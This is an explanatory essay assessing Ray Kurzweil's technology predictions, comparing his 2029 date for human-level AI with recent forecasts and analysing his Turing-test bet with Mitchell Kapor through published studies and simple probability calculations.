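| Forecasts for | Marked by | Right | In between | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
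| 2009 | Second volunteer group | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

For the volunteers, "right" includes weakly true and "wrong" includes weakly false. For Kurzweil, "right" includes essentially correct.

Part of the disagreement comes from how people divide the text into predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), a critique by the science journalist John Rennie, quotes an earlier count in which Kurzweil found 108 predictions for 2009 and claimed 94% of them as correct or essentially correct. By October he had counted 147 in the same book, and his success rate had dropped to 86%.

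Readers of Armstrong's post discussed Kurzweil's prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. This was wrong as a single prediction and half right if split in two, but the correct half was only that local roads would stay as they were.

### Three predictions, word for word

Kurzweil's prediction for 2009 that "individuals primarily use portable computers" was a clear success, and even Rennie accepts it. Most computers were desktops when Kurzweil wrote it. Laptops narrowly outsold desktops worldwide for the first time in the third quarter of 2008, and smartphones had begun to spread.

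Kurzweil also wrote of 2009 that "People typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies". He rates this essentially correct. He gets close to a dozen by imagining someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player, a headset, a notebook computer and a printer, and adds that a multicore processor contains several computers. Few people would count that way, and in the ordinary sense of "computer" the prediction was false in 2009. His prediction in the same sentence that a network worn on the body would link all these machines was further off.

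Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 people would be able to feel virtual reality: "The all-enveloping tactile environment is now widely available and fully convincing." This clearly failed. Several of his other forecasts for 2019 also failed because they assumed that such technology would exist.

### How common is "common"?

Rennie's main complaint is that Kurzweil's predictions have too many loopholes. In 2005, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to build into clothes and surroundings. Taken literally, the prediction was false. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would do a computer's work, it was already true when he made it, since people could buy smartphones in 2002.

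Kurzweil also switches between strict and generous readings of his predictions. He predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009 and insisted that they were. Rennie cites a 2008 market forecast that even by 2015 these chips would make up about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest. But when critics said that hardly anyone wore glasses that project images into the eye, Kurzweil replied that he had never said such glasses would be common, so in both cases he needed only a few products on sale to claim success.

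Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two. He had forecast a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM planned to start one up in 2012. He argues that a few years hardly matter when his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. That is a fair reply to those critics, but a short delay is a large error in a field that grows exponentially. In late 2010, the fastest computer in the world had only about an eighth of the speed he had forecast for 2009. Rennie also points out that an inventor who used these dates to time a product, which was Kurzweil's original purpose for them, could have lost a lot of money.

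Kurzweil's correct predictions may also be less impressive than they look. Admirers praise him for predicting in 1990 that people would use computer networks for everyday information and services, but Rennie notes that the French were already doing this in 1987, on almost three million terminals connected to the national Minitel service.

The volunteers' verdicts have weaknesses too. Some volunteers may not have known about products that existed, and they had less reason than Kurzweil to interpret vague predictions generously. Armstrong thinks even 30% is much better than chance, and calls Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". This seems about right, but we can't tell how much better than chance he did, because no one asked another forecaster to make the same number of equally specific predictions in 1999.

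Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 did much worse than those for 2009, which suggests that he expected change too soon. If he was ten years early, most of the 2019 forecasts should come true by 2029. If technology moves at half the speed he expected, most should come true by 2039, and his 1999 forecasts for 2029 should come true by 2059.

AI doesn't fit that pattern. Kurzweil based his theory on hardware, but one reader discussing Armstrong's results in 2020 observed that Kurzweil had done much better on software. He had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, such as chips made of carbon nanotubes, according to the same reader. Speech recognition, live captions and machine translation had all become good enough for ordinary use within the previous few years.

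### From a century away to a few years

Kurzweil recalls that his date for human-level AI alarmed people in 1999. RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026) quotes him describing a Stanford conference where about 1,000 people met to discuss whether it was realistic. He says they agreed that human-level AI would come but thought it would take 100 years. This is his own account, but Rennie reported in 2010 that neuroscientists and AI researchers still considered the date highly unrealistic, because nobody had more than the faintest idea how to build such a machine.

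By late 2026, some forecasters expected it sooner than Kurzweil did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) present the November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group best known for its scenario "AI 2027". They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Such an AI would be so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

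In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of specialists, who gave much later dates. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A machine passes the Turing test | By 2029 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
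| Panel of experts, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 |
| Panel of superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The panel's dates come with conditions, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out. The AI must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it has arrived. The years in the table also assume that this happens before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts give a 25% chance by 2039, so their overall chance by then is only about

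0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

The panel may be too cautious. It also forecast the longest task, as METR measures it, that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open and more than seven months left in the year, METR estimated that one model had already reached 3.1 hours.

But the AI Futures Project changes its forecasts quickly. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January 2026 that the group had just moved its dates later, with automated coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, because progress was slower than in its scenario. Eleven months after that revision, the group's forecast was back to 2027. The biggest reason was METR's study of Anthropic, but outsiders can't see the study's key evidence. thezvi thinks the group was right to shorten its forecasts,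 but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Kurzweil's date of 2029 is therefore about two years later than one group's forecast and two decades earlier than the other's. The panel answered before METR's study came out and has already underestimated progress once, so the earlier dates deserve more weight than they would have had in the spring. Kurzweil's forecast is no longer extreme, and his date could turn out to be too late.

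### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

It is hard to settle whether human-level AI has arrived because the definition of AGI can be vague, as Kurzweil reportedly conceded in April 2026. But one of his predictions is the subject of a bet with written rules. In 2002 the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor bet him that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 at stake for charity.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) contains the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. A fourth person in the computer's place would often fail the ranking requirement, because usually only two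 or three of the four candidates can rank that high.

Researchers have reported passes on easier versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then choose which was human. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a humanlike character. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

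In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), researchers ran a test in Finnish, expecting the language and culture to be difficult for the model. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, and the model met the researchers' preset standard for a pass. The judges scored 0.03 on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect identification, but with only 36 games, their results are compatible with anything from about −0.3 to 0.36.

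Passing the Turing test may be much harder in longer conversations. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the machine for a person. But it used GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so the older model may explain part of the difference.

A simple calculation shows why length matters. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of giving itself away in any five minutes. Over two hours, or 24 such periods, its chance of getting through is

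0.95²⁴ ≈ 29%

It needs to fool two judges out of three, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.292² × 0.708 + 0.292³ ≈ 21%

To have an even chance, a model would need a less than 3% chance of slipping in each five minutes. Kurzweil could therefore still lose the bet with a model that does very well in a five-minute test. Kapor, or someone he chooses, also sits on the committee that picks the judges, and can press for people who know what to look for.

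Kurzweil hasn't relied on weak evidence to claim that his predictions came true. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, he talked to it, found it poor and published the transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (Press and Appearances, 2014). He expected a long period of such dubious claims.

Barnett (2020) asked forecasters on the website Metaculus, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, whether a machine would pass the bet's test in time, and they put the chance at 85%. On a separate question about a long Turing test with well-informed, adversarial judges, the median date was May 2029, which implies only a little over an even chance by the end of that year. The bet's rules come close to that description, so 85% looks too high. If a machine passes in 2033, Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil has said he would still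 consider his vision of the future essentially correct.

### A right date by another route

Kurzweil expected the software for human-level AI to come mainly from brain scanning. Press and Appearances reports that he gave this as his reason for expecting to win the bet. Developers instead trained large neural networks on data.

His hardware forecast was also wrong. He expected 1,000 dollars to buy one brain's worth of computing in 2023, but that is now due in about 2037. His method adds six years for software, which moves human-level AI from 2029 to 2043. If it arrives in 2029 anyway, it will be because companies spent far more on each system than he assumed, which made up for the slower fall in prices.

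If human-level AI arrives between 2027 and 2031, that would be evidence for Kurzweil's law. Someone in 1999 with no idea when to expect it might have spread the chances evenly over the century, which gives 5% for any five years. If Kurzweil's full argument were sound, the chance of arrival in those five years might have been 50%. On these figures, a correct date would raise the odds that his argument was sound tenfold.

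But his full argument also included brain scanning. Say it gave only a 20% chance that the software would come from somewhere else, compared with 90% if the argument was unsound. Both facts together multiply the odds by

(0.50 / 0.05) × (0.20 / 0.90) ≈ 2.2

These probabilities are illustrative, but any reasonable values lead to the same conclusion. A correct date is good evidence for an argument only if the events leading up to it also matched the argument, and here they mostly didn't.

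The best case for the law treats brain scanning as one method that others could replace. When computing becomes cheap, researchers can try many methods that used to be impractical, including old ones such as neural networks. A forecaster then only needs to know roughly when there will be enough computing power for one of them to succeed, not which one it will be. Kurzweil had mentioned training networks on the world's writing as another possible route. He published his date when others expected to wait a century, and he kept it for 27 years while their forecasts moved towards his. His faith in computing also proved a better guide than Allen and Greaves's complexity brake.

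This is a strong argument for watching computing power, and Kurzweil deserves credit for doing so early and in public. But it gives much less support to his law, because it requires only that computing keep getting more plentiful, whether through better chips or bigger budgets. It would work just as well if evolution had no general tendency to accelerate. Other people started from the same trend. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a review of AI predictions from the turn of 2010, opens its discussion of the future with a chart of the fastest computers over 50 years.

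Kurzweil says he based all these predictions on the law of accelerating returns, so if a correct forecast for 2029 would count in the law's favour, his failed forecasts for 2019 have to count against it. He could answer that the law covers only the price and capacity of information technology, and that convincing virtual reality also depended on other things, but human-level AI depends on other things too.
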